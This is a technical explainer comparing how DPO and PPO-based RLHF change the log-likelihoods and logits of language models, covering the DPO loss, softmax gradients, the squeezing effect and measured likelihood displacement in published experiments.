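# How preference training changes log-likelihoods and logits: DPO and PPO-based RLHF compared

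## What is measured: logits, log-likelihoods and the two training methods

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person, or another model, compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then shifts the model towards answers like it. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), often with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with making ChatGPT's success possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It trains directly on the recorded comparisons, without reinforcement learning. Both methods are still in use. In *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject, Lambert lists Olmo 3,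 SmolLM 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 among recent models whose developers used DPO or a mixture containing it, though he thinks other methods reach higher peak performance.

Preference training often doesn't make the preferred answers more probable. Under DPO, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer can fall while the loss keeps improving, with the preferred answer's probability falling more slowly. Researchers call the fall in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement. It might be an early sign that a training run is going wrong, or it might be harmless, and telling the difference requires knowing exactly what the curves measure.

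### From logits to the log-likelihood of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, the network outputs a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token: it exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In logarithms the rule reads:

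log-probability of a token = its logit − log(sum of the exponentials of all logits)

So the log-probability of one token depends on every logit at that position, including those of tokens that never appear in the text.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so people add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives the log-likelihood. A four-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.25 has a probability of 0.09 and a log-likelihood of −2.4 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Answers of ordinary length have much lower log-likelihoods, of −100 nats or below.

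To score a stored answer, software runs the prompt and answer through the network and records the log-probability of each answer token, given the prompt and the stored tokens before it. The context is the stored text even where the model would have written something else. A log-likelihood therefore measures how probable one fixed string is. If it falls, probability has moved to other strings, but the log-likelihood doesn't indicate whether those are equally good paraphrases or gibberish.

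### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Before preference training, developers usually train the model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect good answers and adjust the model's weights to raise the log-likelihood of those answers. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model then serves as the reference model against which later changes are measured.

In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and a human labeller picks one. This gives a preference pair of a chosen response, y+, and a rejected response, y−. In practice the pairs often come from another source. Rafailov and colleagues had no matching SFT model for their dialogue experiments, so they fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on the chosen responses alone and used it as the reference model. This fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of the chosen responses before preference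 training starts, which matters for reading the curves later.

A pick between two answers is not yet a number that training can use. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has some hidden reward r and that the labeller picks y+ over y− with probability

σ(r(y+) − r(y−)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of being picked, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to both does not change the probability.

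RLHF maximizes expected reward minus beta times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model in training from the reference model. The KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. To estimate it, one draws responses from the model in training, subtracts each response's log-likelihood under the reference model from its log-likelihood under the model in training, and averages the differences. The developer chooses beta (β in formulas), and a large beta keeps the model close to the reference model.

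On paper this objective has an exact solution. The best model gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), and then divides by a normalising constant Z(x) so that everything adds up to one. The trouble is Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response to the prompt x and very expensive to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues got around it by reading the solution backwards. If Δ(y) stands for the change in the log-likelihood of y relative to the reference model, then solving for the reward gives

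r(x, y) = β·Δ(y) + β·log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. What is left is a formula for the labeller's choice that contains nothing but log-likelihoods. DPO trains the model to make the recorded choices probable under that formula:

loss = −log σ(β·Δ(y+) − β·Δ(y−))

The implicit reward of a response y is β·Δ(y). The margin is the difference inside the brackets, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

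Differentiating the loss with respect to the weights takes one application of the chain rule and gives the gradient:

∇loss = −β·σ(−margin)·[∇log π(y+ | x) − ∇log π(y− | x)]

Here π is the model in training and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in weight space in which a quantity grows fastest. Optimisers step against the gradient of the loss, so each step pushes the log-likelihood of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The downward push is known as a negative gradient. Both pushes are scaled by the same factor, β·σ(−margin), which is largest when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round and shrinks as the margin grows.

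Suppose that both responses in a pair start at −100 nats, and that training takes the chosen one to −120 and the rejected one to −150. With a beta of 0.1 the implicit rewards are −2 and −5, and the margin is 3. The loss has dropped from 0.693 (the logarithm of 2, which is where every ordinary DPO run begins, since the margin starts at zero) to 0.049. The factor in front of the gradient has dropped too, from 0.05 to about 0.005. By the measure that DPO optimises, this pair is very nearly finished. Yet the chosen response is now almost half a billion times less probable than before training, because e^20 is about 485 million. The rejected response just fell 30 nats further. Quite different histories produce the same loss:

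| Chosen ends at | Rejected ends at | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | −90 | +4 and +1 | 3 | 0.049 |
| −90 | −120 | +1 and −2 | 3 | 0.049 |
| −120 | −150 | −2 and −5 | 3 | 0.049 |

Rafailov and colleagues write that the gradient increases the likelihood of preferred completions and decreases that of dispreferred ones. This correctly describes what each of the gradient's two terms does by itself, but the two log-likelihoods may not move in those directions during training, because the loss depends only on the gap between them.

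### PPO-based RLHF in outline

PPO-based RLHF can start from the same pairs and has the same objective as DPO, but developers first train a separate reward model. This is often the SFT network with one extra layer that outputs a single number. They fit it to the pairs with the loss −log σ(r(y+) − r(y−)), which is the DPO loss with an explicit score in place of the implicit reward. After that, training no longer uses the recorded responses. Instead, the language model generates new responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO changes the language model's weights so that higher-scoring responses become more probable.

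The score that PPO maximises has the KL brake built in:

total reward = r(x, y) − β·Δ(y)

The log-ratio that serves as the reward in DPO is a penalty in PPO-based RLHF. At a beta of 0.1, a sampled response that has risen 20 nats above its reference log-likelihood loses 2 units of reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that in practice the reward model's score for the whole response is applied only at the last token, while the reference model enters the reward at every token and the optimisation runs token by token.

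A raw reward score is a poor guide to which tokens PPO should make more probable. If every response to an easy prompt scores around 5, a score of 5 is no reason to make one of them more probable than the rest. PPO therefore uses a value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given point in the text. The reward model's output trains both this value function and the language model (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). A token's advantage is an estimate of how much more reward follows from that token than the model gets on average from the same point. PPO raises the log-probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. Within one round of updates, moving a token's probability past a set limit brings no further gain in the training objective. PPO therefore has negative gradients, as DPO does, but they apply to different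 texts.

A large part of the difference between PPO and DPO is which texts they train on. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns from responses that the current model, or a very recent version of it, has just written. DPO in its ordinary form is off-policy, since the preference pairs exist before training begins and other models may have written them. Lambert notes that people who work on preference tuning also use "on-policy" for responses from the checkpoint just before preference training, though in the strict sense these stop being on-policy as soon as the weights change.

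The DPO loss is computed from the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, so every run provides the data to plot them over training. PPO doesn't use these responses once the reward model is trained, and the natural quantities to plot are the reward and the KL divergence on responses newly sampled at each step. To get curves comparable with DPO's, researchers have to score a fixed set of preference pairs separately at successive checkpoints of the PPO run.

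### Reading the curves

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation page for DPO in the TRL training library, lists the metrics that the software records, such as `rewards/chosen`, `logps/chosen` and `logits/chosen`. These names are easy to misread. The "rewards" are implicit rewards, not probabilities or the output of a reward model. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a user saw `rewards/chosen` rise to 15 and `rewards/rejected` fall to −35 and asked what the numbers meant. Dividing them by beta gives the change in log-likelihood relative to the reference model. With a beta of 0.1, they would represent a rise of 150 nats for the chosen responses and a fall of 350 for the rejected ones; with a beta of 0.5, the changes would be 30 and 70 nats. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, so the reward curves of two runs need not share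 a scale even within one paper.

The average logit of the chosen tokens is probably the least informative curve. Adding the same constant to every logit at a position leaves the probabilities unchanged. If all three logits in the toy vocabulary increase by 5, every exponential grows by the same factor, the division cancels that factor, and the probabilities stay at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training can therefore shift this constant without affecting what the model writes. A rising logit also doesn't imply a rising probability. If the three logits go from 2, 1 and 0 to 3, 4 and 3, the first token's logit rises by 1, but its probability drops from 0.67 to 0.21 because the other two logits rise by 3. A change in one token's logit is meaningful only relative to the changes in the other tokens' logits at the same position, and the average over chosen tokens leaves those out.

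In DPO code, "logits" has another meaning. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* reproduces the core of the original DPO implementation, in which a variable named `logits` holds the log-likelihood gap between the chosen and rejected responses under the model in training, minus the same gap under the reference model. PyTorch's documentation has the same variable. In the worked case its value is 30, and multiplying by beta gives the margin of 3 that goes into the sigmoid. The name is defensible, since statisticians call the argument of a sigmoid a logit and DPO is in effect a logistic regression on pairs. But the variable is one number per pair, in nats, and contains no token scores. An increase in it means that the margin is growing, but doesn't show how the raw scores before the softmax have changed.

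A response's log-likelihood is a sum over its tokens, so the same fall means different things for long and short responses. A fall of 40 nats makes a response about 2 × 10^17 times less probable. Spread evenly over 150 tokens, that is 0.27 nats per token, which multiplies each token's probability by about 0.77. A token with a probability of 0.9 would drop to 0.69 and still be the model's most likely choice. Spread over 15 tokens, the same fall multiplies each probability by 0.07, and the model would reproduce hardly any of the original answer.

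A change in a response's log-likelihood can also be concentrated in a few tokens. In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues split the implicit reward of a response into its per-token parts. They took a summary of a Reddit post about a salary negotiation and planted two errors in it, changing a 38k offer to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. The per-token rewards of a DPO-trained model changed mainly at the planted errors and stayed much the same elsewhere. This evidence is qualitative and comes from a few examples, as they acknowledge.

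A plot may show sums or per-token averages, and it is not always obvious which. Hugging Face describes `logps/chosen` as the average log-probability assigned to the tokens of the chosen completion, which could mean an average over tokens or a sum per response averaged over the batch. If the reference model is also the starting model, comparing two logged metrics on a fixed set of pairs can settle this. Beta times the change in `logps/chosen` since the start should equal `rewards/chosen` if the logged values are sums. If they are per-token averages, the product will be too small by a factor of roughly the response length.

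### The meaning of "unstable"

People use the word "unstable" loosely. Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "often unstable", partly because of noise. The policy gradient can have high variance unless a suitable baseline is subtracted from the reward, and the value function meant to supply that baseline can be hard to train. This noise may cause a failure, but a noisy run can still end well. For comparing DPO and PPO, it is more useful to call training unstable only when small updates build up into collapse, degenerate text or a loss of earlier good behaviour.

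In the same paper, Rafailov and colleagues tested a baseline that raised the log-likelihood of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones. It used no reference model and omitted the factor σ(−margin), which shrinks the DPO update as the margin between the two responses grows. When asked to summarise forum posts, the model trained this way wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row. Rafailov and colleagues attributed this to minimising the likelihood of rejected responses without constraint.

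By this definition, a falling log-likelihood alone is not instability. A model that ends with log-likelihoods of −120 and −150 for the pair could now be giving better answers in different wording, or it could be writing "when when when". Telling these cases apart requires sampling from the model or checking which tokens gained the probability that the two responses lost.

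## What one update does to the logits

When two responses lose probability, other responses must gain it, and the softmax alone partly determines which ones. Pushing one token's log-probability up or down also moves every other logit at the same position in a fixed pattern. This pattern explains why pushing a token down can have stranger effects than pushing one up.

### The gradient at one position

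Take a single position in a response, with logits z and probabilities p over the vocabulary, and let c be the token that the stored text has there. Its log-probability is z_c minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials. Raising any logit z_j by a tiny amount raises that logarithm by p_j times the amount. If the logit is token c's own, the first term rises as well, by the full amount, and the net effect is 1 − p_c. For every other token the net effect is −p_j. Put together:

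gradient of log p_c with respect to the logits = one-hot vector of c − p

The one-hot vector has a 1 in the place of token c and 0 everywhere else.

SFT, DPO and PPO all use this gradient, and they differ in what multiplies it. In SFT the multiplier is 1 for every token. In DPO it is the factor β·σ(−margin) from the loss gradient, positive for chosen tokens and negative for rejected ones. In PPO it is essentially the token's advantage. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, writes out the shifts for a token with advantage A and step size η:

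shift of the token's own logit = η·A·(1 − p_c)

shift of any other logit = −η·A·p_j

The shifts always sum to zero, because the probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1 − p_c. When one logit rises, the others fall by the same total amount, each in proportion to its token's current probability.

The factor 1 − p_c weakens an upward push as the token becomes more likely and strengthens a downward push as the token becomes less likely. An upward push has strength 0.99 when the token's probability is 0.01, but only 0.01 when the probability reaches 0.99. A downward push starts out weak on a likely token, but its strength reaches 0.999999 at a probability of one in a million, and log-probability has no lower bound. In DPO, only the outer factor σ(−margin) can weaken the downward push, and it depends on the gap between two whole responses rather than on this token alone.

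A negative gradient on a rejected response applies one such push at each token. Many of these tokens are nearly certain given the text before them, such as the second half of a long word. At a probability of 0.98, the push has a strength of only 0.02. Most of the total push therefore falls on tokens the model was already unlikely to write.

### A worked example with four tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, with probabilities p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.09, 0.01), and the step size is 1. Pushing down token 4 or token 1 shifts the logits by p minus that token's one-hot vector.

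| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Logit shifts from pushing down token 4 | +0.70 | +0.20 | +0.09 | −0.99 |
| Resulting probability | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Logit shifts from pushing down token 1 | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Resulting probability | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

In the first case, the logits of tokens 2 and 3 rise but their probabilities fall, because the sum in the softmax denominator grows by a factor of 1.756. Each token's log-probability changes by its logit shift minus 0.563, the logarithm of that factor. Only token 1, with a shift of 0.70, becomes more probable. Its probability rises by 0.103. Token 4 had very little probability to begin with and loses about 0.008. Over nine tenths of token 1's gain comes from tokens 2 and 3, which the update didn't target.

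Pushing down token 1 has the opposite effect and flattens the distribution. The sum is multiplied by 0.871, whose logarithm is −0.138. The logit shifts of the other three tokens are all greater than −0.138, so all three gain probability.

Two more downward pushes on token 4, with the gradient recomputed each time, change the probabilities to 0.949, 0.038, 0.013 and 0.00006. The log-probability of token 4 falls slightly faster with each step, by 1.55 nats in the first, 1.70 in the second and 1.83 in the third. Token 1 ends up with nearly all the probability.

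### Collision probability and the size of an update

A step size of 1 is far larger than anything in real fine-tuning, so it's worth knowing how the effect behaves in general. Li's main result is a formula for the length of the whole vector of logit shifts, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares:

length = η·|A|·√(1 − 2p_c + C), where C = the sum of the squares of all the probabilities

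C is the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. It is 1/n when n tokens are equally likely and 1 when a single token is certain. In the example, C is 0.538, and the vector has length 1.23 for pushing down token 4 and 0.37 for pushing down token 1.

The length approaches zero when the pushed token is nearly certain. It approaches its maximum, √2·η·|A|, when that token is very unlikely and some other token is nearly certain. Li interprets the formula as self-regulation, in which a confident model makes small updates and so settles down. This interpretation works for pushes up, and for pushes down on tokens the model would probably write. It doesn't work for a push down on an improbable token in a confident model, where the length is already near its maximum and each step brings it closer. In the three pushes above, the length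 goes from 1.23 to 1.29 to 1.34.

The collision probability also determines which bystanders gain. For small steps, a change in log-probability equals the token's logit shift minus the probability-weighted average of all the shifts. Working this out for a push down on token c, another token i gains exactly when

p_i + p_c > C

When the update pushes down token 4 in the example, the left-hand side is 0.71 for token 1, 0.21 for token 2 and 0.10 for token 3. Only token 1's value exceeds the threshold of 0.538, so only token 1 gains probability. When the update pushes down token 1 instead, p_c alone is 0.70, so every other token gains probability. Larger steps raise the threshold, so fewer tokens gain.

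### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named the lopsided case the squeezing effect. They analysed it in a simple softmax model, logistic regression with V classes. The input features stay fixed, and a single step of gradient ascent on the loss changes only the last layer, which turns features into logits. The logit shifts are the same as those above, except that the step size is multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector.

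For this model they prove two guarantees. The class under the push loses probability, and the most likely of the other classes gains some. Beyond that they describe three trends, which usually hold but could have exceptions:

- Classes that were already likely tend to gain, and unlikely ones tend to lose.
- The more peaked the distribution, the stronger the squeezing. In a very peaked one, every class except the leader loses.
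- The less likely the class under the push, the more the remaining classes lose and the more the leader gains.

For small steps, the inequality above accounts for all of these cases. C never exceeds the largest probability in the distribution, so the most likely token always gains unless it is the one being pushed down, in which case all the others gain. In a flat distribution, C equals each token's probability, so every bystander gains. In a peaked distribution, C is high and an unlikely target adds almost nothing to the left-hand side, so a bystander needs a probability of roughly C or more to gain. The usual description that probability flows to "the" top token is incomplete. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.43, C is about 0.40 and both gain.

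Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which extends the earlier work, explains why the leader gains probability. A token becomes less probable when its logit falls or when the softmax denominator, the sum of all the tokens' exponentiated logits, grows. The gradient does both, and raising the leader's logit enlarges the sum more than raising any other logit by the same amount. In the four-token example, adding 0.1 to the logit of token 1 increases the sum by 7.4%, while adding 0.1 to that of token 3 increases it by 0.9%.

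Ren and Sutherland also ran the logistic regression on made-up data with 50 classes. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then used a distribution that favoured classes 5 to 11, with class 11 the most likely. Pushing down class 11 moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. Pushing down class 42 instead, which started at roughly 0.00001, raised class 11 sharply, while classes 6, 9 and 10 fell heavily even though they had also been likely. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 classes, though Ren and Sutherland suspect that a larger effective step size may be the cause. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces these cases and likewise attributes the squeezing to the softmax, since the toy model contains no language and no deep network.

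In off-policy training, rejected responses written by another model or a person are more likely to contain tokens to which the model in training gives little probability, so pushing them down resembles the class 42 case. In on-policy training, the model has just sampled the responses itself, so they consist mostly of tokens to which it gives high probability, and pushing those down resembles the class 11 case. Sampled responses also contain some unlikely tokens, because sampling picks a token with a probability of 0.01 about once in a hundred draws.

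The later papers *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derive the effect by differentiating a token's probability, whereas Ren and Sutherland differentiate its logarithm. This multiplies every logit change by the probability of the token being pushed down. The other tokens' logits still rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the logit of the most likely one still rises most. But the push on a token with probability 0.01 is a hundred times weaker than in Ren and Sutherland's derivation, and it fades as the token becomes unlikely. DPO's loss contains log-probabilities, so its push doesn't have this extra factor. PPO's push doesn't have it either at the start of each round of updates, because the objective divides the token's probability by its value from before the round, which cancels the factor.

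### From one example to another

Training can't move the logits at one position by themselves. It changes weights, and the same weights produce the logits for every other text. Ren and Sutherland therefore ask what a step on one example, x_u, does to the predictions on another, x_o. Their answer is a product of three factors, accurate to first order in the step size:

change in log-probabilities at x_o ≈ −η × (centring at x_o) × (similarity kernel of x_o and x_u) × (loss residual at x_u)

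The product is easiest to follow from right to left. The rightmost factor, the loss residual, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the training example's logits, and it sets the direction and strength of the update. For SFT, the residual is the probability vector minus the one-hot vector of the target token, so the minus sign in front of the product makes the update push the target token's logit up.

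The similarity kernel, technically called the empirical neural tangent kernel, determines how this push affects the logits for the other text. It is computed by taking the gradients of the logits with respect to all the weights, once for x_o and once for x_u, and multiplying the two matrices. The kernel has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry shows how much a push on one logit at x_u changes one logit at x_o. If the logits for the two texts depend on the weights in unrelated ways, the entries are close to zero and the push has little effect on the other text.

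The centring factor depends only on the model's current predictions at x_o. It converts logit shifts into changes in log-probability by subtracting the shifts' probability-weighted average. For the first push in the four-token example, that average is 0.528, so the formula gives changes of +0.172, −0.328, −0.438 and −1.518. The exact changes are +0.137, −0.363, −0.473 and −1.553. Each is 0.035 lower because the formula is only a first-order approximation, and this error shrinks roughly with the square of the step size.

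Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the answer "4" for other images of a 4. It also raises that probability for images of a 9, which look similar, but hardly changes the predictions for images of a 0.

In a language model, each "example" is a prompt together with the response so far, and a response contributes one residual per token. The formula adds up the effects of all the tokens in the training response, so it can be used to study how training on one answer changes the probability of a paraphrase, or of the rejected answer to the same prompt. DPO has two such sums, one for each response in the pair, and each has its own kernel. The effect on any third response is the difference between the two sums. If the third response is more similar to the rejected response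 than to the chosen one, as measured by the kernel, its probability will tend to fall.

Squeezing can spread to other text in the same way. According to Ren, how far it spreads depends on how severe it is in the training example, how similar the other text is to that example, and how confident the model already is on that text.

The formula describes one step, so using it to explain a trend over thousands of steps requires an extra assumption. Ren and Sutherland assume that the ranking of which examples most influence which others stays roughly stable during training, even if the kernel grows or shrinks. This is weaker than the assumption in much of the theory of wide neural networks, where the kernel itself barely changes.

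Their evidence for it is better for digits than for language. On the digit task, they computed the kernel for 200 images over 1,000 passes through the data. Its size changed a lot, but the rankings stayed about the same after a messy early phase. The full computation takes too much compute for a language model, so they divided the observed changes in log-probability by the sizes of the other two factors, which gives a lower bound on the kernel's size, up to the learning rate. This bound was relatively stable in both SFT and DPO, which is encouraging, but the kernel itself could still vary above it.

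### When the two pushes of a pair cancel

The squeezing analysis covers a push down on its own, whereas DPO always combines it with a push up. If both act on the same position with the same preceding text and equal strength, the probability vector appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it drops out:

(one-hot of chosen token − p) − (one-hot of rejected token − p) = one-hot of chosen token − one-hot of rejected token

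Only two logits move. Pushing up token 2 while pushing down token 4 in the example gives probabilities of 0.523, 0.407, 0.067 and 0.003. There is no squeezing, and the chosen token's probability doubles while the most likely token loses probability, whereas before it gained.

Ren and Sutherland's experiments on language models show signs of this effect in DPO, although the result above would suggest that DPO avoids it. Ren's explanation is that the cancellation requires identical contexts, which a preference pair provides only near the start. While the two responses share their opening words, the pushes on those words cancel completely. At the first word where they differ, the cancellation described above applies. After that, the model predicts each response's tokens from a different text, and a push up in one context offsets a push down in the other only as far as the kernel links the two.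 Even in a pair of long answers, the part before the first difference can be very short.

To test this, Ren trained a toy model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens in which each token depends only on the one before it. The "chosen" and "rejected" sequences were random and of equal length, and the two pushes had equal strength. Training on the chosen sequences alone made the predictions flatter, because each upward push raised the probability of a different token. Training on both made the predictions more peaked, with probability concentrating on one or a few tokens in each context. No real preference could have produced these peaks, because the sequences were random. But the model's features were frozen and random, so the experiment shows that unpaired pushes can accumulate but provides little evidence of how strongly they do so in a real network. Researchers also disagree about how well one-step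 arithmetic explains the outcome of a whole run. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examines this question by checking intermediate updates against the finished model's own responses.

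## Measured curves under DPO: both responses usually become less likely

The effect of a single DPO step doesn't determine how a response's log-likelihood changes over thousands of steps. In 2024, several groups plotted log-likelihoods over whole training runs and saw those of the chosen and rejected responses both fall while the margin between them grew. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) lists six papers from that year that report this, including *Smaug* by Pal and colleagues, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* by Pang and colleagues, and *From r to Q*. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) adds NVIDIA's technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, so the pattern isn't confined to small academic models.

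Razin and colleagues gave the phenomenon the name likelihood displacement and a definition. Take a model before and after preference training, and suppose that training lowered the preference loss. Displacement has occurred on the dataset if

average of log π_after(y+ | x) < average of log π_before(y+ | x)

where both averages run over all the preference pairs. It has occurred for a single pair if that pair's chosen response lost log-likelihood. The definition doesn't mention the rejected response, but in ordinary DPO the rejected response must have fallen even further, since otherwise the loss on that pair wouldn't have improved. The same holds for the averages over the dataset, because the loss is a convex function of the margin.

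### Tracking more than two responses

Ren and Sutherland tracked many responses besides the recorded pair. They trained four Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and two Qwen1.5 models (0.5 and 1.8 billion). The training data were 5,000 preference pairs from either Anthropic-HH, a set of human comparisons of assistant answers, or UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 compares answers by different models.

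For 500 of the training prompts, they prepared extra responses, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen and rejected answers, an unrelated English sentence, and the words of the chosen answer in random order. Every 25 updates, during both SFT on the chosen responses and DPO, they scored all of these and averaged the log-likelihoods for each type over the 500 prompts.

| Response to the prompt | During SFT | During DPO |
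|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | Rises throughout | Falls, more slowly than its rephrasings |
| Rejected response | Rises slightly, then falls | Falls, faster than its rephrasings |
| Rephrasings of the chosen response | Rise slightly, then fall | Fall, more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected one |
| Chosen response to another training prompt | Rises, more slowly than the right one | Falls |
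| Unrelated English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls | Falls |
| Chosen response with its words shuffled | Falls from a very low start | Falls |

The SFT column fits the kernel account of how one example influences another. Training on the chosen response also raises the likelihood of similar text, even if the only similarity is that both are normal English. This effect weakens as the model learns the chosen response, and the chosen response's continuing rise then makes the others less likely. Shuffled words resemble the chosen response too little to benefit, so their likelihood falls from the start. An answer to a different training prompt keeps becoming more likely because SFT also trains on that answer directly, and Ren and Sutherland suggest this might be one source of hallucination.

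Under DPO, all the tracked responses became less likely, but their relative declines were what a preference method should produce. Rephrasings of the chosen response fell less than rephrasings of the rejected one, even though DPO trained on neither, so the model learned something about the preference beyond the exact wording of the training responses. This does not explain why all the responses became less likely.

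To look for the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland gave the model the prompt and the chosen response's earlier tokens at each position in that response, and recorded the log-probability of the next token the model now found most likely. Under DPO, the sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 nats within eight epochs (passes through the training data). This 50-nat gain went to tokens that DPO's loss didn't single out, yet it was larger than the 40 nats SFT added to the chosen response, its direct target, which rose from −130 to −90. For a response of 100 tokens, the DPO change would raise the typical probability of the top token from 0.32 to 0.53. Ren and Sutherland attribute the rise to the squeezing effect.

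The "greedy" curve measures the model's confidence by adding up the log-probability of the most likely token at each position, given the chosen text before it. These tokens needn't form a sentence, and the model might never write them in sequence, so the total isn't the log-likelihood of the model's own most likely answer. The most likely token is always at least as probable as the chosen one, so the greedy total can't be lower than the chosen response's log-likelihood. DPO widened the gap by raising the greedy total and lowering the chosen response's log-likelihood. The run was also long, at eight epochs, compared with one to four for the larger models below.

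### What the averages hide

An average log-likelihood can fall because every response became slightly less likely or because a few became much less likely. If nine responses gain 2 nats each and a tenth loses 60, the average falls by 4.2 nats even though most responses became more likely. Long responses are especially likely to dominate such an average.

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) plots the distributions of log-likelihoods for chosen and rejected responses in the UltraFeedback test split, before and after one epoch of DPO on a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B model. Before DPO, most responses of both kinds had log-likelihoods near the top of the range. DPO spread many of these across other values, and both averages fell. Since the model hadn't trained on these test responses, the fall isn't limited to the responses used in training.

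They also measured perplexity on the chosen test responses. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and lower values mean better prediction. It was 19.0 after DPO, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about one in nineteen, and 4.5 after their own variant, which weakens the rejected response's part in the loss. Yet DPO raised scores on MT-Bench, where a GPT-4o judge scores replies from 1 to 10, from 5.64 to 6.51 for Llama 3-8B and from 5.88 to 6.88 for Qwen 2-7B. A model can apparently become much worse at predicting the preferred answers in a dataset and still give better answers of its own.

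Pipano and colleagues tracked how individual responses moved, which a pair of distributions doesn't show. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with preferred and dispreferred summaries, and compared the probabilities of all of the preferred summaries, about 92,900, after each epoch. Of those that became less probable in the first epoch, 99.63% fell again in each of the next three. The median change fell along with the mean, so a few extreme cases can't explain the trend.

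The finding is much weaker in their other setting, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback:

| Chosen responses that fell in epoch 1 and then | Llama-3-8B on TL;DR | Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| fell again in epoch 2 | 99.99% | 93.72% |
| fell in epochs 2 and 3 | 99.74% | 39.99% |
| fell in epochs 2, 3 and 4 | 99.63% | 35.57% |

Almost two thirds of the Qwen responses that fell at first had at least one later epoch without a fall, so the steady decline seen in one run doesn't hold for DPO in general. The percentages also exclude every response that rose in the first epoch. Pipano and colleagues used a beta of 0.01, at which a margin of 3 requires a gap of 300 nats between the two responses, compared with 30 nats at a beta of 0.1. The factor σ(−margin) therefore takes much longer to shrink, which allows large falls.

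In the Llama run, the summaries did get worse. GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries better than the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Chosen log-likelihoods also fell in the DPO-Shift experiments, where quality improved, so the direction of the curve alone wouldn't have shown whether quality was rising or falling.

### Whether the fall is expected

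In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that the chosen response's log-likelihood should fall under the usual training recipe. Their argument starts with responses sampled from the reference model. For any later model π, the average change in their log-likelihood is

Σ π_ref(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

where the sum runs over all possible responses to a prompt. This is simply the definition of the KL divergence with its sign reversed, so the average can't be positive, and it is zero only if the model hasn't changed. The responses come from the reference model here, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF uses responses from the model in training.

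Suppose there are three possible responses, and training changes their probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The most likely response gains 0.34 nats, and the others lose 0.41 and 0.69. Weighted by the starting probabilities, the average change is −0.09 nats, even though the response that was most likely under the reference model became more likely.

The formula alone doesn't determine what happens to chosen responses, which may be quite different from the reference model's samples. If both responses in each pair come from the reference model, the average log-likelihood of the chosen ones can rise as long as that of the rejected ones falls further. But developers commonly create the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. If it fit them perfectly, its samples would have the same distribution as the chosen responses, whose average log-likelihood could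 then only fall. DPO would have to move probability to responses outside the dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues warn could cause overfitting.

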